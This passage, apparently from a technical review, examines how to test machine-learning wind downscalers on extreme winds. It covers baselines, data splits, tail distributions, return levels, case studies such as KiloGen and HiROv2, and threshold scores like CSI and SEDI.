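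Station readings and grid-cell values also represent different quantities. A value in a 3 km cell is the mean wind over about nine square kilometres, while the wind at a point inside it fluctuates from minute to minute. If the one-minute averages at a point were independent and normally distributed around a cell mean of 30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the highest of the 60 in an hour would average about 34.6 m/s. Compared with that peak, a downscaler that gave exactly the right cell mean would seem 13 per cent too weak. Real one-minute averages are correlated with their neighbours, which narrows the gap, but a best-track estimate gives the highest sustained wind anywhere in the storm, which widens it. Part of the difference between ERA5's cyclone peaks and the best-track values therefore comes from comparing different quantities. To keep this out of the score, a tester can compare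 cell means with ten-minute or hourly station means. When testing against best tracks, it helps to score the fine physics model as well, to see how far it falls short.

### Baselines that separate the possible causes

Interpolating the coarse field to the fine grid adds no new information, so a downscaler has to at least beat it. As the table shows, a trained network can have a clearly lower average error than interpolation and still fail to beat it on the power spectrum.

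For extreme winds, quantile mapping is a harder baseline to beat than interpolation. At each grid point, it finds the percentile of the current coarse wind in the coarse record, then substitutes the wind at the same percentile of the fine record. If the 99th percentile at a point is 12 m/s in the coarse data and 17 m/s in the fine data, a coarse wind of 12 m/s becomes 17 m/s. Strong winds then occur about as often as in the fine record, with very little computation. But the method cannot shift a misplaced storm or locate a narrow band of strong wind within a coarse cell on a given day, and it has to extrapolate for any wind above the highest on record. If a downscaler reproduces extreme winds better than interpolation but no better than quantile mapping, it may have learned little more than a local correction.

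When a study applies quantile mapping to one model's output, it should do the same for the others. *Generative climate downscaling enables high-resolution compound risk assessment by preserving multivariate dependencies* (2026) applies it to both a diffusion model and an older type of generative network. On days with typhoon-related low pressure, the older network still had large, spatially coherent temperature errors and the diffusion model did not. Since both received the same correction, the difference must come from the networks themselves.

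Comparing a model with a regression network of the same architecture separates the effect of the training loss from the effect of model size. In *Assessing the Geographic Generalization and Physical Consistency of Generative Models*, Saccardi, Pierzyna and colleagues (2025) trained CorrDiff to predict CERRA from ERA5 over central Europe and also scored its regression stage alone. The RMSE for the eastward wind was 0.971 m/s for CorrDiff and 0.978 m/s for the regression stage. The diffusion stage barely changed RMSE, so any benefit has to appear in the spread, the spectrum or the tail.

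When stations are the reference, a high-resolution physics model can also serve as a baseline. *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (Sun, 2025) compares learned downscalers with CMA-MESO, the Chinese weather service's regional model. The regression fields were smoother than the physics model's, and smoothest when the input came from another neural network. The physics model needs more computation than any other baseline, but it is the one a weather service would have to replace.

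### Splitting the data

Wind fields an hour apart are nearly the same. If a tester picks test hours at random, almost every one has close neighbours from the same storm in the training set, and a network can score well by memorising them. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones prevents most of this leakage.

The later years may still be too similar to the earlier ones to show how a model will do in new conditions. In the benchmark by Rampal and colleagues, models trained only on 1961–1980 underestimated future changes in temperature and rain, while models also trained on 2080–2099 did considerably better. *Less is more* (2026), a study of extreme heat, finds that a downscaler's error depends on how far the target climate is from the training data. The tester can compute that distance from a reanalysis before running any fine-resolution simulation.

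Withholding a region from training is a harder test. When Saccardi and colleagues tested a version of CorrDiff trained on central Europe, its mean absolute error for the eastward wind rose from 0.66 m/s in that region to 1.07 m/s in Iberia and Morocco and 1.02 m/s in northern Scandinavia. CorrDiff had the lowest RMSE in central Europe, but an ensemble of networks trained to optimize a probability score did better in both new regions.

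### Withholding the strongest storms

Neither kind of split guarantees that the test contains a storm stronger than any in training. To see how a model handles such a storm, a tester can remove the strongest storms from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a global forecast emulator, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* "Gray swan" is their term for an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data.

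The team made four reduced versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015. One left out every sample with a sea-level pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. A control version lost the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. Of the other two, one lost strong storms only in the western Pacific and the other only in the North Atlantic. The team trained five networks on each version and five on the full data, 25 in all. The test set was 20 storms from 2018–2023 that stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours, the study's equivalent of Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

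The networks trained on the full data and on the control data predicted the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though their storms were somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones predicted storms that nearly stopped strengthening close to the 988 hPa limit of their training data and barely got below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than that limit, these networks weakened it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm.

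The usual scores did not reveal this failure. Global and tropical RMSE, storm tracks and forecasts of Category 1 and 2 storms were similar whether or not the training data included strong storms.

Some skill carried over between oceans. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that Category 5 storms there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa, and matched the fully trained networks on 3 of the 13 storms in that basin. The North Atlantic result was similar. All the training sets also included deep mid-latitude cyclones, which get their energy from temperature contrasts and have a different wind structure. Networks whose only examples of very low pressure were these cyclones could not predict strong tropical storms.

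The same group found this kind of transfer for rain in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They studied the April 2024 storm in Dubai, where ERA5 shows a peak of 60 mm in 12 hours. The local maximum in the training data was 33 mm, yet GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The team then briefly retrained it on data that capped rain at 30 mm in similar storms elsewhere but left the Dubai data unchanged. Its forecast fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the circulation correctly. GraphCast had evidently learned about such rain from other regions.

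A generative model had a more favourable result in one experiment. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld from training 96 rainstorms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. The model generated 32 versions of each storm from its initial rainfall, and many reached into the withheld range. This may have been an easier test, because the training data could include a shorter storm with the same peak intensity as a withheld one.

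None of these experiments involved a wind downscaler. A downscaler has an advantage over an emulator because its coarse input already shows that a storm is strong, but the advantage may be small. The Shanghai network that Niu and colleagues trained without typhoons recovered almost none of the wind missing from Typhoon Yagi. Anyone repeating the experiment with a downscaler should copy the Chicago control, since a network can also do worse because it has less training data.

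### Thresholds and the number of storms

Fixed thresholds make sense when a speed has a practical meaning. *Kilometer-Scale AI Downscaling of Atlantic Hurricanes with Generative Ensembles* (2026) uses thresholds from 15 to 30 m/s, which include the speeds forecasters use to map the extent of a storm's winds. Over varied terrain, though, a wind of 20 m/s may occur every week on a summit and never in the valley below, so a pooled score mostly reflects the summits. A local percentile gives every point the same number of events, but the 99th percentile in a sheltered place may be a wind of 8 m/s, which does no damage, so it helps to report scores for both kinds of threshold.

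The wind-speed threshold should be a percentile of the reference data, and the same threshold should apply to the model. If a model's winds are always a fifth too low and each dataset's threshold is its own 99th percentile, the model exceeds its threshold at exactly the same hours as the reference and gets a perfect score. With the reference's threshold for both, the model misses many of the events.

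The 88 or so hours a year above the 99th percentile at a point may come from only half a dozen storms. A model that is too weak at noon will probably still be too weak at one o'clock, so the hours are not separate pieces of evidence. If n hours fall into storms of m hours each, and errors within a storm have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent hours. For 88 hours in storms of 15 hours with ρ = 0.75, that is about eight. Treating all 88 as independent would make the margin of error 3.4 times too small.

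Resampling by storm avoids this. The tester groups the hours into storms, draws the same number of storms at random with replacement, and recomputes the score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the scores gives an interval for the result. When comparing two models, the tester should use the same draws for both. Records of the same storm from different stations should stay together, because they are evidence about only one storm.

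The test record also needs to be long enough to show whether a bias is real. Perkins and colleagues could not tell from a single test year whether a dry bias in the south-western United States was real, and had to run their emulator for longer. Studies of single storms provide even weaker evidence. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) warns that conclusions from isolated cases are hard to generalise. For example, it cites evidence that machine-learning emulators tend to make the most intense cyclones too weak, but also that GraphCast predicted the Dubai rain well.

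A simulated reference can provide far more data. *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation* (2025) tests its models on 560 years of simulation from a 12 km regional model driven by four global models that the developers kept out of training. That gives 560 annual maxima at each point, but the test does not measure errors in the regional model.

### A station test driven by real forecasts

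In *Universal Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026), Molinaro, Siegenheim and colleagues at the weather forecasting company Jua tested a downscaler under conditions close to daily use. They trained one diffusion model on pairs of ERA5 and CERRA fields from 2014 to 2023 to refine temperature, pressure and 10-metre wind over Europe from about 25 km to 5 km. They blurred the ERA5 input by random amounts during training to prepare the network for forecasts that are smoother than a reanalysis.

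They then applied the downscaler, without further training, to forecasts from three machine-learning emulators (Microsoft's Aurora, ECMWF's AIFS and Jua's own EPT-2) and two physics models (ECMWF's IFS and the American GFS). The test ran from July 2024 to June 2025, with forecasts up to 90 hours ahead and about 10,000 stations as the reference. The downscaler generated 16 members for each forecast, and the team interpolated the fields to the station locations.

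The 16-member average wind speed had an RMSE about 3 to 8 per cent lower than the raw emulator forecasts and 4 to 9 per cent lower than the raw physics forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a whole ensemble lies from the observed value, often improved by 15 to 30 per cent at short lead times.

Much of the CRPS gain could come just from having an ensemble. For a single forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error. If errors follow a normal distribution, replacing that forecast with a very large ensemble with the same centre and the right spread lowers the expected score by 29 per cent. With 16 members and the formula used in the study, the reduction is about 25 per cent. The study doesn't include a simple ensemble made by adding random errors of a realistic size to the raw forecast, which would have shown how much the fine detail contributes.

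It does include a regression network with the same architecture, tested on EPT-2 forecasts. Both networks improved on the raw forecast, and the diffusion model had a consistently lower RMSE for wind than the regression network. That is a little surprising, since in theory the average of 16 members from a perfect generative model has an RMSE about 3 per cent above that of a perfect regression model. The gap could arise because both networks learned from reanalysis pairs, which makes neither ideal for real forecasts, or because one trained better than the other.

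The design rightly uses real forecasts from very different systems as inputs, station observations from outside the training data as a reference, and a test year that follows the training period. But it has no perfect-prediction run, so it cannot separate the downscaler's errors from those of the forecasts. It also includes neither quantile mapping nor a fine-resolution physics model as a baseline.

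For extreme winds, the larger problem is the choice of scores. The study reports no thresholds, percentiles or power spectra. Averaging 16 members smooths the winds, and most station hours have ordinary winds, so the results would look much the same if every member were too weak in storms. The same forecasts and observations could show whether the model reproduces extreme winds if individual members were compared with station observations at speeds above each station's 99th percentile, and the year were resampled by storm to estimate the uncertainty.

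## Comparing the tail of the wind-speed distribution

In the ten-cell example, RMSE ranked the smooth forecast S ahead of the sharp but misplaced forecast D. Comparing distributions reverses that order. The truth has eight cells at 10 m/s and two at 30. D has the same values in a different order, so its distribution matches the truth exactly. S has two cells at 10 m/s and eight at 15, so its peak is only half the true one. This comparison ignores where the winds occur, but it exposes weak peaks. It needs only the fields the tester already has, so it is a sensible test to run first.

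### Histograms, quantile plots and ratios

To draw the histogram, the tester pools the wind speeds from the model and the reference separately, then counts how many fall into each bin, say 1 m/s wide. The counts need a logarithmic axis, because on a linear one the bars above the 99th percentile are too short to see. If the model produces too few extreme winds, its curve falls below the reference curve at high speeds.

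The gap between the curves can look much larger when measured in frequency than in wind speed. Suppose the frequency of winds above a given speed falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every extra 2.5 m/s. A model that is 3 m/s too weak at 30 m/s is 10 per cent low in speed, but it produces winds above 30 m/s only 30 per cent as often as it should.

A quantile–quantile plot shows the gap in speed by plotting the model's wind speed against the reference speed at each percentile. If the distributions match, the points lie on the diagonal. If the model's tail is too weak, they bend below it. The model-to-reference speed ratios at the 99th, 99.9th and higher percentiles summarize the difference in the tail. In the ten-cell example, the ratio at the 90th percentile is 1 for D and 0.5 for S.

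Ensemble members should enter the pool individually rather than as an average, because the four members of ensemble E all have the true distribution but their average is S. On a latitude–longitude grid, each value should also be weighted by the area of its cell, because a cell at 60° north covers half the area of one at the equator.

The highest percentile worth reporting depends on how many independent storms exceed it. If k independent storms exceed a percentile and the tail is exponential with scale a (given above as 2.5 m/s), the standard error of that percentile is about a/√k. With ten storms the error is 0.8 m/s, and it stays about the same even if those storms cover ten thousand grid cells.

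Fitting a smooth curve to the tail reduces the noise. Payez, Stoffelen and colleagues (2025), in *An extreme value method to study decadal hurricane wind trends*, pooled 15 years of satellite winds over whole ocean basins, such as the Caribbean, because a single grid cell has too few hurricane winds. They read percentiles up to a high threshold straight from the data and fitted a curve above it. Let Q(1 − p) be the threshold, the speed that the wind exceeds a fraction p of the time. The speed that is λ times rarer is then approximately

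Q(1 − p/λ) = Q(1 − p) + a(λ^γ − 1)/γ

where a sets the scale and γ the shape. When γ is zero, the tail is exponential and the last term becomes a ln λ. For a 99.9th percentile of 20 m/s and a = 2.5 m/s, an exponential tail puts the 99.999th percentile at 31.5 m/s. A slightly shorter tail, with γ = −0.1, puts it at 29.2 m/s.

Payez and colleagues found that the choice of curve made little difference. Their results were very consistent up to the 99.999th percentile whether they used an exponential fit, a fit with a free shape parameter or no fit, and agreed within their uncertainties up to the 99.9999th. They estimated those uncertainties by resampling blocks of data, for the same reason that a tester resamples by storm.

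A model trained on ECMWF data could look a third too weak against a hurricane record purely because the measurements are calibrated differently. ECMWF's winds agree well with moored buoys, while hurricane forecasters rely on dropsondes, instruments that aircraft release into storms. One conversion formula that Payez and colleagues cite turns 30 m/s on the buoy scale into 44.7 m/s on the dropsonde scale.

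### Return levels and their uncertainty

Engineers and insurers usually want a return level. The 100-year return level is the speed that the highest wind of the year has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. To estimate it, the tester takes the highest wind of each year at a point and fits the generalised extreme-value (GEV) distribution, which *Improving Predictions of Convective Storm Wind Gusts through Statistical Post-Processing* (2025) gives as

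F(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

F(x) is the probability that the year's highest wind is at or below x. The location μ sets the typical maximum, the scale σ sets how much it varies from year to year, and the shape ξ determines how fast the tail falls. Solving F(x) = 1 − 1/T for x gives the T-year return level. If μ is 20 m/s, σ is 2 m/s and ξ is zero, the 10-year level is 24.5 m/s and the 100-year level is 29.2 m/s.

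Short records make such return levels very uncertain. With those values, and with the shape parameter known to be zero, a fit to ten annual maxima gives a 100-year level with a 95 per cent interval of about ±5 m/s. A model 10 per cent too weak would be off by only 2.9 m/s, which is within that interval. A hundred years of data narrow the interval to ±1.6 m/s, though estimating the shape as well widens it again. Liu et al. (2025), in *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*, found the same problem for heat. Return levels fitted to a 36-year sample depended heavily on which years it contained, so they tested their model against a withheld 660-year climate simulation.

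In a perfect-prediction test, the model and the reference cover the same storms, so the tester can draw the same years for both in every resample and compute an interval for the difference between their return levels. Much of the chance variation in which storms occurred then cancels out.

Using only one value per year also discards most storms. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps the peak of every storm that exceeds a high threshold and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, the same family of curves that Payez and colleagues used. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile and repeats the fit on 100 independent datasets to show how widely the estimates vary. With plentiful data, the choice of method makes little difference. For temperature in an ensemble of 10,560 simulations, *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation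 and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) reports nearly the same extremes from GEV fits, threshold fits and raw percentiles, although the GEV fit was more likely to fail numerically.

*Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) uses return periods to compare winds about 1.5 km up in two global emulators with those in ERA5 for 1979–2024. Both emulators have 1° cells, but one was trained on squared error and the other is generative. At long return periods, winds were significantly too weak in the squared-error model and in a conventional climate model, MPI-ESM1.2-HR. The generative model stayed closer to ERA5. Pooling several simulations extended its return periods beyond 45 years, but ERA5 is a single historical record, so the comparison is least certain for the rarest winds.

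Return-period plots are easy to misread because a return period that is too long means the winds are too weak. *Using Generative Models to Produce Realistic Populations of UK Windstorms* (2025) compares four networks that generate storm fields. The diffusion model's return periods for winds of 10 to 30 m/s were too long at all four test sites, from London to the North Sea. An older type of generative network made strong winds too common over the North Sea, where its return periods were too short.

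### Small and large shortfalls: IPSL-AID and KiloGen

*IPSL-AID* is an easy case for wind because its coarse input is already fairly close to the reference. The paper interpolated ERA5 from 0.25° to 2.25°, trained a diffusion model and a regression network to recover the original, and tested them over the whole globe in 2021, a year outside the training data. At the 99.5th percentile of the eastward wind, the coarse input was only 0.70 m/s too low, and both networks came within 0.1 m/s of the reference. For the northward wind, the coarse input was off by 1.10 m/s, the regression network by 0.07 m/s and the diffusion model by 0.04 m/s.

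These percentiles understate the smoothing, because most of the wind is already in the input. The developers also compared the detail that each model added, which is its output minus the interpolated input. The regression network's added detail had a narrower distribution than the true detail, while the diffusion model's had the correct spread.

Percentiles of wind components measure extreme wind poorly. The 99.5th percentile of the eastward component covers only strong westerlies, because strong easterlies have large negative values. A 20 m/s south-westerly contributes only 14 m/s to each component. A tester should compute the speed at every point before taking percentiles. The reference here is also ERA5, whose cyclones are too weak.

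*Diffusion posterior sampling enables zero shot kilometre scale wind forecasting* presents KiloGen, which refines ECMWF forecasts from 25 km to 3 km over Shanxi, a mountainous province of northern China. Its diffusion model learned the structure of 3 km wind fields from a year of regional physics simulations. As the model generates a field, a correction at each step pulls the field's coarse average towards the ECMWF forecast. In a much harder test, the developers compared the results with hourly observations from about 1,000 stations from January to March 2025.

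Above the 99.9th percentile of the observations, every product's winds were too weak. Where the observed quantile approached 20 m/s, the ECMWF forecasts stayed near 12 to 14 m/s and KiloGen reached about 16 m/s, so KiloGen made up between a third and a half of the ECMWF shortfall.

Two of the developers' choices probably account for part of the rest of the shortfall. They verified the average of ten members, which smooths the peaks, and did not report the quantiles of single members. They also clipped each wind component in the training fields at 12.3 m/s, five times a common scale of about 2.46 m/s. A 20 m/s westerly therefore becomes a 12.3 m/s one, and no training field can contain a speed above 17.4 m/s, reached when both components are at the limit. The sampler clips its intermediate estimates to the same range, so the model practically cannot produce 20 m/s winds. The developers suggest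 that local exposure and gusts explain the remaining shortfall, but the clipping alone would cause a shortfall.

KiloGen and the other forecasts had similar errors when observed winds were low or moderate. For observed winds above 16 m/s, KiloGen's RMSE was about 10 to 11 per cent below that of the 25 km forecast and 8 to 10 per cent below that of ECMWF's finer 0.1° forecast. At stations above 2,000 metres, its RMSE was 4.08 m/s, against 5.72 for the 25 km forecast. Because the group above 16 m/s contains only hours when the observed wind was strong, a model can lower its error there just by raising all its winds. But KiloGen's RMSE over all hours also fell, by 7.9 per cent, so a general increase in speed doesn't fully explain its gain.

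### HiROv2 over a year and in 72 cyclones

The Allen Institute's HiROv2 had the most thorough tail test of the three. Kwa and colleagues trained it on 2014–2022 output from X-SHiELD, a 3 km global physics model, and tested it on 2023, using coarsened X-SHiELD fields as input. Over the whole year, its wind-speed histogram closely followed the reference. At the 99.9999th percentile, its wind speed, rain and pressure were all within 3 per cent of the reference. These results followed changes to the training that mattered most for the far tail of the wind distribution.

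For each of the 72 tropical cyclones of 2023, the team took the time when the coarse wind peaked and compared the eight generated versions with the reference on two measures of strength. One was the highest 10-metre wind in any cell. The other was integrated kinetic energy (IKE), the energy of the moving air in a layer one metre thick, counting only cells with at least tropical-storm wind:

IKE = ∫ ½ρU² dA, over the area where U ≥ 18 m/s

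U is the 10-metre wind speed and ρ is the density of air, which the team set to 1 kg/m³. The area is a box 8° wide centred on the storm's point of lowest pressure.

HiROv2 reproduced the storms' integrated kinetic energy (IKE) well, with an RMSE of 0.7 terajoules (TJ) over all storms and below 1 TJ for storms with peak winds above 50 m/s. The storms' average wind profile, from the centre outwards, had nearly the right shape, peak and radius of strongest wind, except that the innermost winds were about 20 per cent too strong because the generated eyes were less symmetrical than the real ones.

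Peak winds scattered much more widely, and storms with a reference peak above about 40 m/s tended to be too weak. For a typhoon near the Philippines on 27 October 2023, with a reference peak above 75 m/s, the peaks were biased low across the eight versions.

Some of this shortfall would appear even with a perfect generative model. Suppose the part of a storm's peak wind that is predictable from the coarse fields averages 35 m/s, with a standard deviation of 8 m/s between storms, and unpredictable detail adds a random part with a standard deviation of 5 m/s. The reference and the model each draw that random part independently. In most storms with a reference peak of 55 m/s, the reference's random part raised the peak, so a perfect model's peaks for those storms average only 49.4 m/s. Likewise, storms that the model puts at 55 m/s have reference peaks averaging 49.4 m/s.

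Sorting each set of peaks separately and comparing them in a quantile–quantile plot avoids this effect. Kwa and colleagues do not report that comparison, so the size of the real shortfall is uncertain, but there is a hint that it isn't zero. When they ran HiROv2 on output from their coarse emulator, the histogram for 2023 was slightly low between about 35 and 80 m/s, even though over ten years the emulator produced somewhat more strong cyclones than X-SHiELD (409 against 388 with coarse winds above 18 m/s).

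The surplus of strong cyclones had the opposite effect on IKE. Over ten years of emulator-driven storms, the IKE distribution matched X-SHiELD's up to about the 75th percentile, but its tail was too long above that.

IKE is not very sensitive to the peak wind, because most of a storm's energy is in its broad outer winds. For example, if a storm has 60 m/s winds in an eyewall 15 km wide, 30 km from the centre, and 25 m/s winds from there out to 200 km, the eyewall holds about 5 TJ and the outer winds 38 TJ. Lowering the eyewall wind by a tenth, to 54 m/s, reduces the total by about 1 TJ, or 2 per cent. An error of that size is similar to HiROv2's RMSE for the strongest storms. IKE is a better guide than the peak wind to a cyclone's potential storm surge, but wind damage to a building in the eyewall depends on the peak.

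### Why the pooled histogram can pass

The 2023 histogram contains about 70 billion values, from about 48 million cells at 1,460 six-hourly times. About 70,000 of them lie above the 99.9999th percentile. The peak winds of the 72 cyclones account for only 72 values. Even if HiROv2 had lowered all 72 to just above that percentile, the percentile would not have changed.

The 70,000 values also come from few storms. The eyewall in the example above covers roughly 250 cells, so 20 six-hourly snapshots of it contribute 5,000 values, and 14 such storms could supply the entire top millionth. A match at that level therefore depends on perhaps one or two dozen cyclones. If one storm is 10 m/s too weak and another 10 m/s too strong, their errors can cancel when the values are pooled.

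Places with moderate extremes, such as Senj, have little effect on the pooled distribution, because the town supplies only 1,460 of the 70 billion values a year. Kwa and colleagues found that downscaled winds there in 2014–2023 were about 15 per cent too low from the east and east-north-east, the directions of the Bora. The force on a wall would then be about 28 per cent too low. The bias was almost the same whether the input was coarsened X-SHiELD data or emulator output, so the downscaler causes it. Nine of those ten years were also in the training data, so unfamiliar weather does not explain the bias.

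For a single Bora event, by contrast, the wind distribution over the surrounding region agreed well with the reference across 16 generated versions, but the position of the strongest winds varied between them. This may explain the bias at Senj. If the real wind follows a fixed gap in the mountains and the model sometimes puts it elsewhere, the town would get too little strong wind even though the regional distribution is right.

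To find such failures, a tester should repeat the histogram for each storm, station and type of terrain, and show how much the generated versions differ. Perkins and colleagues did this for rain in one landfalling cyclone, generating 128 members and plotting the band that contained 95 per cent of their histograms. Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues compared wind distributions within the region of each of two cyclones. Their final configuration matched the tail of the target, though its peaks were slightly low. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (Legasa, Doury and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion models reproduced the long-run statistics of rain very well, but that the range of their ensembles missed some extreme events.

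Testers can also check single storms against observations. *Kilometer-Scale AI Downscaling of Atlantic Hurricanes with Generative Ensembles* describes a system that runs a regional emulator on coarse boundary data and refines the emulator's output with a diffusion model. Its developers compared peak winds in 20 Atlantic storms with the best-track record. The physics simulation that supplied the training data had errors that generally grew with storm strength, and the learned system added moderate errors to these. The learned system beat an older regression downscaler in all 20 storms with ERA5 as input, and in 15 with a different analysis.

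### What quantile mapping repairs

Quantile mapping targets the distribution directly, so it has an advantage in pooled tests. The KiloGen study includes a quantile-mapping baseline, which the table compares with the other products. The RMSE change is relative to the 25 km ECMWF forecast, and the last column is the average over the 13 strong-wind events.

| Product | Change in overall RMSE | RMSE in strong-wind events (m/s) |
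|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, 25 km | – | 2.16 |
| The same, interpolated to 3 km | −5.9% | 1.97 |
| Interpolated, then quantile-mapped | −1.0% | 2.13 |
| ECMWF, 0.1° | −4.0% | 2.03 |
| KiloGen | −7.9% | 1.86 |

Quantile mapping undid most of the gain from interpolation. Squared error favours forecasts that vary less than the truth, so stretching the winds to a realistic range increased the error. The poor RMSE is therefore not evidence that the mapped winds have the wrong distribution, but it shows that the mapping added no information about where and when the wind was strong. Averaging ten members lowers KiloGen's RMSE, so part of its lead comes from smoothing.

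The baseline was also a crude version of the method. The developers used a single mapping for all of Shanxi, so a ridge and a valley with the same interpolated wind received the same correction. A separate mapping for each grid point would have been a stronger baseline. The target distribution came from the regional physics model rather than the stations, so the mapping would copy any bias in that model.

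Quantile mapping cannot sharpen a blurred feature, even with a perfect map. In the ten-cell example, eight cells of S have a wind of 15 m/s, and any rule that depends only on speed must give all eight the same new value. Raising them to 30 m/s restores the peak but makes the band four times too wide and doubles the RMSE from 7.7 to 15.5 m/s. D already has the right distribution, so quantile mapping leaves it unchanged and D's band stays in the wrong place.

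The same limit applies to whole storms, because correcting the wind at each point cannot create a storm that the climate model did not simulate there. *DySCo* (2026) compares its generative downscaler for climate projections with BCSD, a standard method that combines quantile mapping with interpolation, by tracking tropical cyclones through the downscaled fields. BCSD produced conspicuously few tracks over the Gulf of Mexico and failed entirely to reproduce where storms make landfall there, while DySCo and another generative downscaler, GenFocal, came closer to ERA5.

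## Scoring forecasts of winds above a threshold

Unlike a pooled distribution, threshold scores can distinguish the truth from D, the ten-cell forecast with a sharp band in the wrong place, because they compare the model with the reference cell by cell and hour by hour. For each cell and hour, the tester records whether the model exceeds a chosen wind speed, such as 25 m/s, and whether the reference does.

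### The two-by-two table

Each comparison has one of four outcomes.

| | Reference above threshold | Reference below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Model above threshold | hit (a) | false alarm (b) |
| Model below threshold | miss (c) | correct rejection (d) |

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 forecasts, the reference exceeds the threshold 100 times. A smoothing model, which seldom reaches the threshold, has 20 hits, 10 false alarms, 80 misses and 9,890 correct rejections. A sharper model has 45 hits, 55 false alarms, 55 misses and 9,845 correct rejections.

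The fraction of correct forecasts is a poor guide here because a model that never forecast a strong wind would score 99.0 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for the smoothing model and 98.9 per cent for the sharper one. Almost all of the 10,000 cases are correct rejections, so the scores that meteorologists use for rare events largely or entirely exclude them. In the table, n is the total number of forecasts.

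| Score | Formula | Smoothing model | Sharper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection (POD) | a / (a + c) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| False alarm ratio (FAR) | b / (a + b) | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Frequency bias | (a + b) / (a + c) | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Critical success index (CSI) | a / (a + b + c) | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Equitable threat score (ETS) | (a − r) / (a + b + c − r), with r = (a + b)(a + c) / n | 0.18 | 0.29 |
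| Symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) | given below | 0.63 | 0.76 |

POD is the share of observed events that the model forecast, and FAR is the share of its forecast events that did not happen. Neither score is enough alone. The smoothing model has the better FAR because it forecasts strong wind only when the signal is very clear, and a model that forecast strong wind everywhere would have a perfect POD.

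Frequency bias is the number of forecast events divided by the number of observed ones, whether or not they coincide. The smoothing model produces winds above the threshold only 30 per cent as often as they are observed. ECMWF uses this ratio as its basic check on forecasts of extreme wind, and adds SEDI to measure skill.

The frequency bias of a smooth field changes with the threshold. *PARDIG* (2026), which presents a model that estimates global rainfall from satellite data, reports that ERA5 and ECMWF's high-resolution forecast have rain above 0.2 mm an hour too often, but that their frequency bias drops rapidly towards zero beyond 5 mm an hour. Likewise, the smooth ten-cell forecast S has eight events at a threshold of 12 m/s while the truth has two, a bias of 4, and it has none at 25 m/s. Testers should therefore plot the bias against the threshold.

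CSI is the share of all forecast or observed events that were hits. Gilbert devised it in 1884 to score tornado forecasts, and some weather services call it the threat score. ETS subtracts r, the number of hits expected by chance. When events are rare, r is small (1 for the sharper model and 0.3 for the smoothing model), so ETS and CSI are nearly identical.

SEDI also uses the false alarm rate, F = b / (b + d), which is the share of non-events that the model wrongly forecast as events. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio, but here it is only 0.001 for the smoothing model and 0.0056 for the sharper one. With H for the POD, let U = ln[F(1 − H)] and V = ln[H(1 − F)]. Then

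SEDI = (U − V) / (U + V)

SEDI approaches 1 for a nearly perfect forecast and is 0 for a random one.

### What happens as events get rarer

POD, CSI and ETS usually fall as the threshold rises, and geometry explains much of the decline. Baldwin and Kain, in *Sensitivity of Several Performance Measures to Displacement Error, Bias, and Event Frequency* (2006), represent the observed and forecast events as two circles and vary their sizes and the distance between them. Two equal circles with their centres one radius apart have a POD of 0.39 and a CSI of 0.24, however large they are. Winds above a higher threshold cover a smaller area, so the same position error in kilometres is larger relative to the radius. If a model places a storm 20 km from its true position, the CSI is 0.52 for a patch of strong wind with a radius of 40 km, 0.24 for a radius of 20 km and zero for a radius of 10 km.

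Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, use a power law to describe how the probability of detection (POD) declines as events become rarer. If an event occurs in a fraction p of cases, the fraction of cases that are hits typically behaves like αp^β for small p, with β at least 1. POD is this fraction divided by p, so it behaves like αp^(β − 1) and shrinks to zero as p does, unless β is 1. The resulting low scores can suggest that no model has any skill for extreme winds, or that a model has become worse when only the threshold has changed.

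SEDI measures how quickly hits become rarer as the threshold rises. For a model with a frequency bias of 1, the false alarm rate F is close to p when p is small, so SEDI approaches (2 − β)/β as p approaches 0. Random forecasts have β = 2, because the model and the reference each exceed the threshold independently with probability p, so their limit is 0. The unbiased model in the table has α = 1 and β = 1.25, which gives a limit of 0.60.

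| Event frequency | POD | CSI | ETS | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Ferro and Stephenson applied the same reasoning to 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. POD fell towards zero as the rain threshold rose, while SEDI and two related indices settled near two thirds.

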